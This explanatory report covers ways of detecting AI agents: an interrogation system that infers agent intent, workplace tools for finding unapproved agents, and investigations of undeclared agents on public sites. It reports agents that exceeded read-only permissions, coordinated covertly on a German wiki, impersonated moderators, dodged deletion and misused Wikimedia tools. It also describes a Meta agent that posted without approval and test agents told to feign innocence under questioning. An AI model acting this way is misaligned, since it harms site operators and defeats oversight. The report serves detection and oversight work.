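People may know that an account belongs to an agent without knowing what the agent is for. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bot-Mod, a system that questions an agent to infer its intent. The researchers designed it for Moltbook, so they assume that the other party is an agent. Bot-Mod questions agents whose posts have already passed an ordinary filter for harmful content.

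Bot-Mod chooses among five intents, which the researchers derived from real Moltbook posts:

- Organic contribution means taking part in the discussion with no hidden aim. This is the only benign intent.
- Subtle promotion means steering readers towards a product or service while seeming neutral.
- Narrative pushing means advancing a political or ideological position while seeming even-handed.
- Elicitation means getting others to reveal passwords, keys or settings, or to take some action.
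- Spam means posting irrelevant or repetitive material while trying to sound helpful.

Before asking any questions, Bot-Mod estimates how likely each intent is from the post alone. This estimate is called the prior. To get it, Bot-Mod shows the post to a moderator model, Qwen3-8B, and prompts it for the most likely label. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), so Bot-Mod can read the probability of each label's first token. This gives five numbers, one for each label, without having the model rate its own confidence.

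These raw probabilities are far too extreme, so the program flattens them. It raises each to the power 1/T, where T is 7.86, and rescales them to add up to 1. It then mixes in a small equal share for every intent so that none starts at zero.

Bot-Mod next asks up to three questions, all drawn from research on interviewing suspects and sources. One is an unexpected question about process, such as how the agent chose where to post. Another asks for specifics that a moderator could check, such as the exact links the agent has shared. The last confidently claims that the agent is serving some goal outside the discussion and invites the agent to correct the claim. This is known as the Scharff technique, after a German interrogator in the Second World War. The program picks each question at random from four versions.

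Bot-Mod scores an agent's answer by how probable it would be under each intent, rather than by asking the moderator model whether it sounds honest. For each intent, it starts a new session, tells the model that the intent is its own goal, and averages the log probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the agent's exact answer. An answer that a covert advertiser would be likely to give therefore gets a higher score under subtle promotion.

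Some personas make almost any answer look probable, so Bot-Mod applies a base-rate correction. The researchers paired answers from their training data with other people's posts and calculated the average score under each intent. Bot-Mod subtracts this average, so the corrected score measures how much better or worse than usual the intent explains a particular answer.

**The update.** The program then multiplies the current probability of each intent by

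exp(β × (score − usual score))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers set β to 15.4. Since the score is an average per token, this gives every answer the weight of about 15 tokens of evidence, however long it is.

Bot-Mod stops questioning an agent when the probability of either "benign" or "malicious" reaches 98%, or after three questions. It flags the agent if the combined probability of the four malicious intents is at least 50%.

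### A worked example with two intents

The numbers in this example are invented, except for Bot-Mod's settings. An agent has praised a cryptocurrency wallet, and the only candidate explanations are organic contribution and subtle promotion. The moderator model assigns these probabilities of 90% and 10%. Flattening changes them to 57% and 43%, and mixing in an equal split makes them 56% and 44%.

The agent's answer to the question about process has an average log-probability of −1.90 under organic contribution and −1.95 under subtle promotion. The usual scores for this question are −1.85 and −2.00, respectively, so the answer scores 0.05 worse than usual for an organic contributor and 0.05 better than usual for a promoter, even though its raw score is slightly higher under organic contribution.

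The program multiplies 0.56 by exp(15.4 × −0.05) = 0.46, and 0.44 by exp(15.4 × 0.05) = 2.16. The products are 0.26 and 0.94, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives subtle promotion a probability of 78%. The program does the same calculation for the other two questions.

| Question | Corrected score, organic contribution | Corrected score, subtle promotion | Probability of subtle promotion afterwards |
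|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 44% |
| Process | −0.05 | +0.05 | 78% |
| Checkable specifics | +0.01 | −0.01 | 73% |
| Confident claim | −0.07 | +0.08 | 96% |

The probability never reaches 98%, so Bot-Mod uses all three questions. It then flags the agent, because 96% is well above 50%.

### How well Bot-Mod did

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested the system on agents they had created. GPT-5 wrote hidden instructions for each agent, and the agents ran on three small language models. Some agents posted in the seven Moltbook communities that the training data came from, and others posted in six new ones, including communities on art and politics.

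The main measure combines two F1 scores, with 70% of the weight on separating malicious from benign agents and 30% on naming the right malicious intent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malicious agents that a method flags and the share of flagged agents that are malicious, so it is high only when both shares are high. The table also shows how many agents of each kind were flagged in the familiar communities.

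| Method | Combined F1, familiar communities | Combined F1, new communities | Malicious agents flagged | Benign agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 0.684 | 67% | 9% |
| Majority of 11 labels from the moderator model | 0.602 | 0.600 | 50% | 5% |
| One label from the moderator model | 0.601 | 0.600 | 50% | 6% |
| BERT, an older language model trained on the posts | 0.591 | 0.519 | 55% | 10% |
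| Label after step-by-step reasoning | 0.508 | 0.541 | 42% | 6% |
| AgentXposed, a rival interrogation system | 0.500 | 0.492 | 47% | 24% |
| Label revised after self-criticism | 0.426 | 0.392 | 50% | 19% |

Questioning noticeably improved Bot-Mod's score, which was 0.610 in the familiar communities with the prior alone. It helped about twice as much with comments as with posts, which are longer and reveal more before any questioning. The request for checkable specifics added almost nothing, so most of the improvement came from the process question and the confident claim.

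The scoring method mattered most when agents tried to hide. The researchers told the malicious agents to behave innocently if a moderator questioned them. When a language model read the answers and gave its opinion, the share of malicious agents it caught fell from 64% to 53%. The share Bot-Mod caught rose slightly, from 67% to 71%, apparently because a sudden claim of innocence doesn't resemble what an ordinary participant would say. But the agents' instruction was only one sentence long, and an operator who had studied the published questions could prepare much better answers.

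Bot-Mod also did best on a separate set of simulated LinkedIn conversations, in which agents posed as recruiters or journalists to extract information. It scored 0.867 at telling malicious from benign, compared with 0.795 for AgentXposed.

### Limits of interrogation

In the test, about 43% of agents in the familiar communities were malicious. On the real Moltbook, 10a Labs labeled only about 1.5% of posts as malicious. If 1.5% of agents were malicious too, then out of every 1,000 agents, Bot-Mod would flag about 10 of the 15 malicious ones and 89 of the 985 benign ones, so about nine in ten flagged agents would be benign. A flag could help a moderator decide whose posts to read more closely, but it wouldn't be enough to justify a ban.

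The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the moderator model. Bot-Mod flagged 27% of benign agents in the familiar communities with Llama 3.1 in place of Qwen3, and 35% with Mistral 7B, even after the researchers refitted the settings. The combined F1 alone would not have revealed the higher false alarm rate with Mistral, because it was 0.738, slightly higher than with Qwen3.

Bot-Mod can only choose from its list of intents. An agent with some other purpose, such as coordinating an attack with other agents, would get whichever label fitted its answers best. The list also has no label for an agent that means well but causes damage by accident. The simulated agents' intents came from instructions that GPT-5 had written, so the results show how well Bot-Mod recovers an operator's instructions, not whether it could detect an aim that an agent had developed on its own.

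The system also needs the agent to answer. In the experiment, each agent learned that a moderator was reviewing it and replied to every question. A social network for agents could require its members to answer, but people on an ordinary forum may well ignore a confident accusation of hidden motives or take offence at it. Bot-Mod doesn't assign a likelihood to silence, and its usual scores come entirely from language models, so it has no basis for judging a person's reply.

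## How do organisations find agents in their own workplace channels?

An employer can compare a list of approved agents with records from its chat and email systems, its computers and its network. These records can expose an agent whose messages read like a person's, because they don't depend on the wording. They work best when staff use agents openly on company equipment, and they often can't show whether the agent or the employee wrote a message.

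Unlike a person in a chat, an employer may own the laptop an agent runs on, issue its account, manage its network and decide which apps can post in company channels. The agents an employer is looking for are also easier to find than those a platform looks for when it screens for fraud. Canale and Soulis expect most unapproved agents to belong to well-meaning employees who want to work faster, don't hide what they are doing and may not know that a policy exists.

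### An inventory of approved agents

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly recommend starting with a registry of AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and the registry should tie that identity to approved roles. The organisation should then regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running and deny access to any that aren't listed.

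Commercial products now do part of this work. Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365 in May for $15 per user per month. It keeps a registry that distinguishes agents that work with an employee's access from those that have their own. Administrators can block or delete an agent from the registry, or assign it a new owner.

Few organisations seem to have a current list of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in autumn 2025 for *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*. It found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments. The share with some kind of list is probably higher, since a spreadsheet updated every quarter wouldn't count as a real-time inventory.

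The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 such professionals in January 2026 for *Autonomous but Not Controlled*. In the past year, 82% had discovered an agent they hadn't known about, most often in internal automation or scripting environments. Yet 68% were confident that they could see their agents, so at least half the respondents gave both answers. These answers can be compatible, because an organisation that looks carefully will find more agents. But the announcement's headline, that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", overstates the finding, because the respondents were reporting agents they had already found.

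Companies that sell security products for agents paid for both surveys and helped write the questions. The closest official figures come from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which ran from August to December 2025. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary for businesses in Northern Ireland, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of those had security measures for its risks. These figures cover AI in general, but a business without such measures is unlikely to keep an inventory of agents, so the Alliance's 21% is plausible.

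### Permissions in chat and email

An agent that connects to a chat or email system as an app needs a token, a secret string that proves what the app may do. Slack's *Understand app permissions* explains that people see every permission an app requests before they install it, which may include reading the channels they belong to or posting messages for them. If a workspace requires approval for apps, its owners can refuse the app or grant only some of the optional permissions, according to Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace*. A mail system that issues tokens this way can show which apps may read, send or delete an employee's mail.

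An app's permissions can change after installation, so a single review at that point isn't enough. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists the events that large organisations can retrieve. One event records that an app has gained more access, which could reveal that an approved note-taking app can now post messages. Another records that Slack kept an app's token active, usually because the person who owned or installed the app had left. That app may keep running with nobody responsible for it. In the Alliance's January survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

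Permissions show what an app could do, but not whether its messages come from a language model or a fixed script. An agent that uses an employee's own login may not appear in the list of apps.

### Programs and network traffic

The employer can look for such an agent on the computer where it runs. Security software already lists the programs installed on company machines, and Microsoft has added a page that shows which managed Windows devices are running OpenClaw. If an employee writes an agent in Python, though, the computer shows only that Python is running.

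Most agents contact a model over the internet, so the company can also compare its network traffic with a catalog of AI services. The traffic shows that a laptop contacted OpenAI, for example, but not which program did, so an approved app and an unapproved script that use the same provider look alike. A model that runs on the laptop itself produces no such traffic.

Agents can also be identified from the size and timing of encrypted data packets. Canale and Soulis cite a system that did this with an F1 score of 0.866. But similar methods have revealed the topics of people's conversations with chatbots, which an employer doesn't need to know to find unapproved software.

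### Agent Detector

Canale and Soulis combined these kinds of evidence in Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program. Their definition of an agent is the one given at the start of the report, but the program applies a narrower test. It looks mainly for a process that communicates with a known AI service and has also started a command shell, which lets software run commands on the computer.

A detection rule has to check the name of the remote service as well as the pattern of processes and connections, because ordinary software often behaves like an agent. Suppose one script contacts Anthropic every five seconds and runs a command after each reply, while another does the same with a public index of Python packages. Canale and Soulis call such a pair "behavioural twins". A rule based only on the pattern has to flag both or neither. The service's name separates them, but it isn't enough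 alone, because a simple chat program also contacts Anthropic.

Canale and Soulis's taxonomy has nine classes: coding agents run from the command line, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, AI assistants inside other editors, programs that run models locally, browsers with agents, agent frameworks, home-made agents, and the infrastructure that serves agents, such as programs that supply them with tools. They also distinguish six layers of evidence and compare what a commercial coding agent and a home-made one left in each.

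| Layer | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Recognised by its install path | None, appears as Python |
| Running processes | Started command shells | Started a command shell |
| Network | Connected to Anthropic | Connected to Anthropic |
| Installation | Editor extension, package and launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Recent activity in its project folder | None |

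Agent Detector identifies services and products using a catalog of 39 tools and 184 addresses and address patterns. Some providers have their own range of internet addresses, so a connection to that range is good evidence of contact with that provider. Others share addresses with unrelated websites. For those, the program checks the computer's record of recently looked-up domain names, which lasts only minutes, and also requires a command shell before it treats the process as a probable agent.

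### How well it worked

Canale and Soulis ran the controlled test on one laptop. Twelve synthetic agents contacted AI services and local stand-ins for them and ran harmless commands, which left an agent's traces without doing real work. For comparison, the test also included nine harmless workloads, among them three behavioural twins and five ordinary programming tasks. Canale and Soulis ran each program five times and counted it as flagged if a detector caught it in most runs.

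| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation, a false alarm rate of 44%. Agent Detector had a 100% hit rate and no false alarms, but it caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs each. Across all runs, it made 56 of 60 possible detections. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, it caught 11 of the 12 agents.

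These numbers are weak evidence of how well the program would work across a whole company. With only 21 cases, the true hit rate could be as low as 74% and the true false alarm rate as high as about a third. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after seeing it fail on five of those cases, so those five were no longer independent tests. Each scan also came within seconds of an agent starting, when the evidence was fresh, but the program is meant to scan once an hour.

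A separate experiment better shows how well hourly scanning works. The researchers ran an agent that was connected to its provider only part of the time, scanned it at 40 random moments, and found it in 15 scans (38%). If a similar agent works through four hourly scans, each with the same independent chance of finding it, at least one will succeed about 85% of the time. An agent that runs for only a few minutes a day will usually go unnoticed. The program missed agents that ran too briefly, ran where it couldn't look, or used a service it couldn't recognise.

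The catalog also goes out of date. It had no entry for OpenClaw, the best-known agent framework of the year, so only the program's general rules could find it.

### What a message log records

Finding an agent on a laptop doesn't show which messages it sent or whether anybody wanted it to send them. For example, The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

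A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level and said no user data was mishandled. The agent was a company tool, so an inventory would have listed it as approved. A log of its messages could have contained the following.

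| Field | What to record | In the Meta case |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the agent | The person, the task and the permissions | An engineer, to analyse a question |
| What it read | Messages, documents and tool results | At least the colleague's question |
| What it sent | The text, the channel and the time | Technical advice on an internal forum |
| Who approved the message | The person, the time and the exact version approved | Nobody |

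The record of what an agent read can explain a strange message. For example, the agent may have followed instructions that somebody hid in a web page. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging each retrieved document's identifier, source, age and hash (a short code that changes if the text does). An investigator can then check whether the agent saw the version that is online now.

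Some workplace software already logs some agent activity. When Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, edits a document for a user, the log entry identifies Slackbot and includes a reference to a chat message.

The log also needs protection from the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs. It also warns that complete logs can become very large and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find.

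### Two measures from the log

The same guidance calls for human approval before high-impact actions and for ways to undo them, but doesn't define a measure of either. An organisation can calculate two such measures from the log.

The **unapproved share** is the percentage of agents' high-impact messages that were sent without approval. If agents sent 200 such messages in a month and 12 had no approval, the share is 6%.

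The result depends on what counts as high-impact. Messages that commit money or disclose personal data are obvious candidates, but at Meta an answer on an internal forum might not have seemed important until somebody acted on it. The guidance says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

The organisation must also decide what counts as approval. In the Muse case, "Allow Always" covered a sale the account's owner had never seen. A stricter rule would count a message as approved only if a person saw its final text and recipient. Even then, a share of zero could mean that employees approve everything without reading it, so it helps to check how quickly they approve messages and how often they refuse.

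**Reversal time** is the time from sending a message until a person withdraws or corrects it. Suppose reviewers find seven messages that should never have been sent. Employees withdrew five of them after 4, 10, 20, 45 and 90 minutes, and two are still in place. The median of the five is 20 minutes, but this leaves out the worst cases. If the two remaining messages count as the slowest, the median of all seven is 45 minutes.

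Removing a message may not undo its effects. Deleting the forum post at Meta would not have closed access to the exposed data once the second employee had changed the system. The log should therefore record separately when someone removed the message and when someone repaired the damage.

Quick reversal matters because few organisations stop agents automatically. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 11% of respondents said they automatically block an agent's action if it exceeds the agent's permitted scope, while 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry. These measures don't cover agents the organisation hasn't found, so an employer with a poor inventory could report excellent results.

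### Privacy, personal devices and shared logins

Looking for agents also means watching employees. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files, but its hourly record of active agents gradually becomes a timeline of when each person works with one. A message log is more intrusive because it may include colleagues' private messages that an agent has read. An employer can reduce the intrusion by deleting the text after a short period, and can still calculate both measures from the times, the approvals and the reviewers' decisions.

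Canale and Soulis write that under European data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, usually its legitimate interest in security, and may collect only what that purpose requires. It must inform employees and should expect to carry out a formal assessment of the risks to them. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because an employee can't easily refuse. French law also requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor staff, and the French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

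Agent Detector shows employees a notice listing the agents it has found, which they must acknowledge, but it doesn't block the agents. The notice returns at every scan that still finds the agent, so a false alarm could interrupt someone every hour. Microsoft's scans, by contrast, run silently, according to its deployment guidance. An employer can run a silent trial to measure false alarms before turning on the notices, but must still tell staff about the monitoring before the trial starts.

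Organisations mostly can't check personal devices for agents. Canale and Soulis exclude these devices from their method, and an employer usually has no right to scan an employee's own phone. An agent on that phone can still post in the company chat, where only account and app records might reveal it. Strict blocking on company laptops may push more agents onto personal devices, which is one reason Agent Detector informs people instead.

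Agents that act through an employee's own login are a problem even on company equipment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, funded by the security company Aembit. In 31% of organisations, agents could operate under human users' identities, and 43% relied on shared service accounts. The survey found that 68% couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's, including some organisations that had approved their agents.

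Giving each agent a separate account makes its messages easier to attribute and lets the employer shut the agent off without locking out the employee. When an agent shares an employee's login, evidence from the device is a poor substitute. On one author's laptop, Agent Detector listed two background services of AI applications as active, but such services run even when nobody is using the application. If that person's account sent an abusive message, the finding would show that AI software was running on the computer but would be weak evidence of who wrote the message.

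## How are undeclared agents found on public sites?

In 2026, investigators identified undeclared agents on public sites mostly by what the agents wrote, and many of the agents used names that pointed to a company. A public site, unlike some employers, has no list of approved agents to compare with its records, so investigators search edit histories and network records for activity that no ordinary visitor would produce. Such activity can be convincing evidence that agents were present, but only the company that ran them can confirm it from its own logs.

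### A dormant wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking programmers. It is based in Graz, Austria, although news reports called it a "German website" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*). Hardly anyone still used it; von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, counted 20 edits in the previous ten years.

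On May 24, 2026, AI agents began posting lists of links on a public wiki. A moderator noticed on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Activity increased sharply on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, an average of one every 47 seconds. They stopped abruptly on June 22, except for a final burst on July 1 and 2.

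The agents had to look up the answers to sets of questions online, usually five questions per set. In one example, they had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then as little as 65 seconds for each later question. An agent that already had the answers would do much better, so the agents used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and leave notes for one another. Their developer had meant them only to read the internet, but they had found a way to write on it.

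The researchers describe the task as a test of web research, and the names of the wiki pages fit that description because they refer to subjects such as construction wages. Some news reports misdescribed the task. For example, Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes it as probably a test of hacking ability.

### How the researchers found it

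Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader who now does AI research, told Reuters that they found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July, and the researchers wanted to know whether other agents had been active elsewhere.

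They started with the kinds of site where an agent could leave text. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list categories of software that agents in this position might be able to write to. The list included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, the second one it named was UseModWiki, an old wiki program. DseWiki appears to run on that program or a close relative. The model's answers were only suggestions, but they narrowed the search from the whole internet to a few types of neglected site.

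The agents were easy to notice once the researchers looked at the right wiki, because they had made thousands of edits to a site that normally gets two a year. The same messages might have gone unnoticed on a busy forum.

The researchers also rebuilt much of what the moderator had deleted from DseWiki's history, which keeps every edit longer than 64 characters. Some shorter edits are permanently lost. The researchers published the data, without personal information or ordinary human edits, so that others could check their conclusions. They had no access to the agents' internal reasoning, which OpenAI holds and which would be better evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

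### What the moderator had seen

The moderator of a German wiki noticed the agents' posts in early June but treated them as spam. This was reasonable because unwanted lists of links break the rules of almost any wiki, whoever posts them. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* incorrectly reports that nobody noticed the agents until late August.

Later events gave better clues that this was not ordinary spam. An ordinary spam script posts its links and moves on, without discussing how a moderator deletes pages. Here, the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and on June 19 an agent noticed and made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would survive longer. The wiki also had a notice that a "deletion sweep appears active alphabetically".

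Von Arx and colleagues report that the agents also impersonated the site's moderators. The name on an edit to a wiki like this is therefore poor evidence of whether a person or an agent made it.

The wiki's operator spent hours on the clean-up. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not contacted him.

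### How many posts?

Published counts run from 13,000 to 18,000, partly because they cover different periods and sites.

| Count | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 | Edits in the week from June 16 | Willison |
| 13,400 | Posts on DseWiki over about six weeks | Cornelißen |
| More than 15,000 | Agents' edits on DseWiki | Reuters |
| About 17,000 | Suspected agent edits on DseWiki | eSecurity Planet |
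| About 18,000 | Posts on all the sites in the original investigation | Von Arx and colleagues |

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives the clearest explanation of the two highest figures. Ars Technica assigns all 18,000 to DseWiki, which is about 1,000 too many. "More than 15,000" is compatible with 17,000, but Cornelißen's 13,400 is too low to be a count of the same edits and may rest on a different definition of a post.

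None of these figures is a count of agents. Ars Technica reports 3,700 different self-given names, which is about five posts per name, but an agent could have used several names or shared one with other agents. The number of edits also overstates how much new material the agents wrote, since some edits created backup copies of existing pages.

### Who ran the agents?

The researchers had four kinds of evidence about the operator, and each was open to some other explanation.

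**Names.** Some agents called themselves "OpenAIResearcher" or "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone can type such a name, so this is weak evidence by itself.

**Network addresses.** eSecurity Planet reports that 98.5% of the suspected edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure, which rents out computers. This fits a company running many agents in a data centre, but other companies rent from Azure too. The remaining 1.5% would be about 255 edits. Von Arx and colleagues also found agents using Amazon's and DigitalOcean's cloud services and Tor, which hides where a connection comes from.

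Some related traffic carried the label ChatGPT-User. OpenAI says its systems use this label when they fetch a web page in response to a ChatGPT user's request. Any program can send the same label, so a site also has to check the IP address the request came from. A genuine visit shows only that OpenAI's service fetched the page, perhaps because a member of the public had asked ChatGPT about it.

Addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21, and the agents stopped the next day. On June 26, 33 such addresses visited, and that day accounts for 30% of the activity the researchers attribute to individuals at OpenAI. They conclude that OpenAI had discovered the message board and probably shut the agents down. This is plausible, but the agents could also have stopped because a scheduled set of tests had ended. The burst in July shows that if OpenAI did step in, it didn't stop everything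 at once.

The posts described the same kind of timed task repeatedly and in great detail. This content is the best evidence against a hoax, because a prankster could easily have invented an account called OpenAIResearcher but would have had little reason to write thousands of notes about wage statistics. It is weaker evidence of which company was responsible, because other developers could give their agents similar tests.

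The evidence is much stronger together than any one part of it. A hoaxer would have had to get the names, the addresses and the content right, and then stop the day after OpenAI's visit. Another developer's agents would have had no obvious reason to use OpenAI's name. Still, the link to OpenAI was an inference until the company acknowledged that the agents were its own, after Reuters published the story on September 4.

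A company's name also doesn't identify a particular group of agents. Von Arx and colleagues think the agents on the wiki were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, even though OpenAI ran both. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to that attack and so did not belong in a report about it.

Anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls OpenAI's silence a cover-up because the company left the wiki out of both its technical report of August 26 and its reply to a congressional letter on August 31. If the researchers are right about the June visits, OpenAI could have said who ran the agents about ten weeks before anyone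 outside the company asked.

### The search for more sites

Within hours of the data's publication, the independent German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. The agent found sites that the original report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

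By September 10, volunteers on a chat server called Swarmchasers had linked probable agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Von Arx and colleagues had added ten sites to their own report, while a Fortune (2026) headline gave the number as 12. Different people compiled these totals at different times, and nobody has shown how far the lists overlap, so adding them together could count some sites more than once.

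The new finds are weaker evidence than DseWiki. Axios notes that most consist of a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, though it had promised a framework for disclosing similar events. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the finds pointed to activity before and after the period the original report covered.

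One of the researchers told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." The total number of sites could be estimated the way ecologists estimate an animal population, by taking two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, but this requires knowing how many sites two separate searches both found. Suppose one team finds 10 sites and another finds 14, with 7 in common. The second team found 70% of the first team's sites. If it also found 70% of all the sites, there are 14 / 0.7 = 20, of which the two teams have found 17.

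This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently, but Wiedermann-Möller started from the other researchers' data. Both searches would therefore tend to miss any site where agents used different names and phrases, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate.

### The Wikimedia investigation

Wikimedia sites are far busier than DseWiki and have many more people watching them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, decided to check whether agents had been active there too. Selena Deckelmann published its findings in a statement on October 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement closely and divides the activity into three kinds:

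- Agents edited Wikimedia wikis without the approval that bots need. None of the edits were to pages that general readers would see, and almost all involved testing. A few were "potentially malicious" attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites.
- Agents tried to use Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts for its community, for the same purpose, and failed. Other agents used it to take notes on their tasks.
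- Agents sent heavy automated traffic to Wikimedia's services, which "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of them in May. The French article *Wikimedia affirme que des agents IA d'OpenAI ont tenté de pirater* puts this traffic at millions of requests.

A volunteer reviewing recent edits could have found only the first kind. The heavy traffic left no text on any page, so finding it required the foundation's server records.

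The foundation also published a list of the edits, so other people can look them up in the wikis' public histories, see what changed, and search for the same text elsewhere. But they can't tell from the list who made the edits, because a wiki's public history shows an account or IP address but not the company that ran the software.

The statement hedges its attribution, referring to agents that the foundation "believes" OpenAI operated and describing the agents that took notes as "likely operated by OpenAI". Some of the coverage was less careful. The headline of Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, says without qualification that OpenAI agents tried to edit pages and compromise the notes tool. Greig also writes that the edits "were not published", when the statement says only that they did not appear on pages visible to general readers. The headline of Holt (2026), in *Wikimedia links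 OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, mentions the outage without the statement's "may".

The foundation could not establish that the traffic caused the outage. Agents may have added to a load that would have brought the service down anyway. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It also did not find that the agents had used its sites to coordinate, as they had on DseWiki, and said the notes in Etherpad "did not appear to turn into coordination."

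The investigation also concentrated on OpenAI's agents, so it was likely to find those and not another company's. The result is little evidence about whether other developers' agents were active on Wikimedia sites. To find unknown agents, investigators would have had to start from unusual behaviour rather than from one company's known traces.

### Archives and incident databases

Both investigations examined activity from months earlier, which was possible only because somebody had kept a record. It therefore helps to collect such records continuously, before anyone knows what to look for.

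The Moltbook Observatory Archive uses a program to regularly copy public posts and comments from Moltbook, the social network for agents, into a dataset that anyone can download. The program posts nothing itself. Researchers can study text that its authors have since deleted, and check one another's results on the same data.

Moltbook could not check who wrote its posts, so an archive of them may include human writing, and a detector trained on it could learn from mislabelled examples. Gaps in the archive are also ambiguous. The gap left by Moltbook's shutdown, for example, would look the same if the copying program had stopped instead.

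Incident databases collect reports of events that somebody has already noticed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that processes news stories automatically. A language model writes the summaries, which are labelled "AI generated".

The monitor has at least three entries on DseWiki. The incident began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), which appeared on the same day, dates it to spring 2024. Probably the news stories said only "May" or "this spring" and the model filled in the year.

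Two days later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the wiki incident and the Hugging Face attack in one entry, although the researchers attribute them to separate groups of agents. It also described the agents on the wiki as having escaped containment. Those agents already had permission to read the internet and had found a way to write to it.

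Someone using these entries to count incidents by year could record one case in 2023 and another in 2024, when there was only one, in 2026. The entries are useful for finding the original reporting, but any date or count taken from them needs checking. The AI Incident Database, which preserved the r/changemyview moderators' post, relies on submitted reports that human editors review. That review should catch more such mistakes, but it takes more work. No database of reported incidents can include agents that nobody has noticed.

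### Agents that leave no name

Some of the most useful records came from services that were not designed to monitor agents. The website urlquery.net scans suspicious web addresses for security threats and publishes the results. Agents used it to reach pages they could not open directly, and each request left a public record. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

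These agents had no accounts and gave no names. Cable and colleagues linked some of them to the DseWiki agents by their targets, tactics and timing. The agents' requests sought data from many of the same sources that appear on the wiki, and thousands of the requests from mid-April onwards used one distinctive technique. This activity collapsed on the same day as that on DseWiki.

The shared end date is good evidence of a connection. If the two were unrelated, and the urlquery activity was equally likely to collapse on any of 100 days, the chance of a match would be 1%. But investigators who compare many features of two sets of records will sometimes find a match by luck, so the shared targets and technique matter as well.

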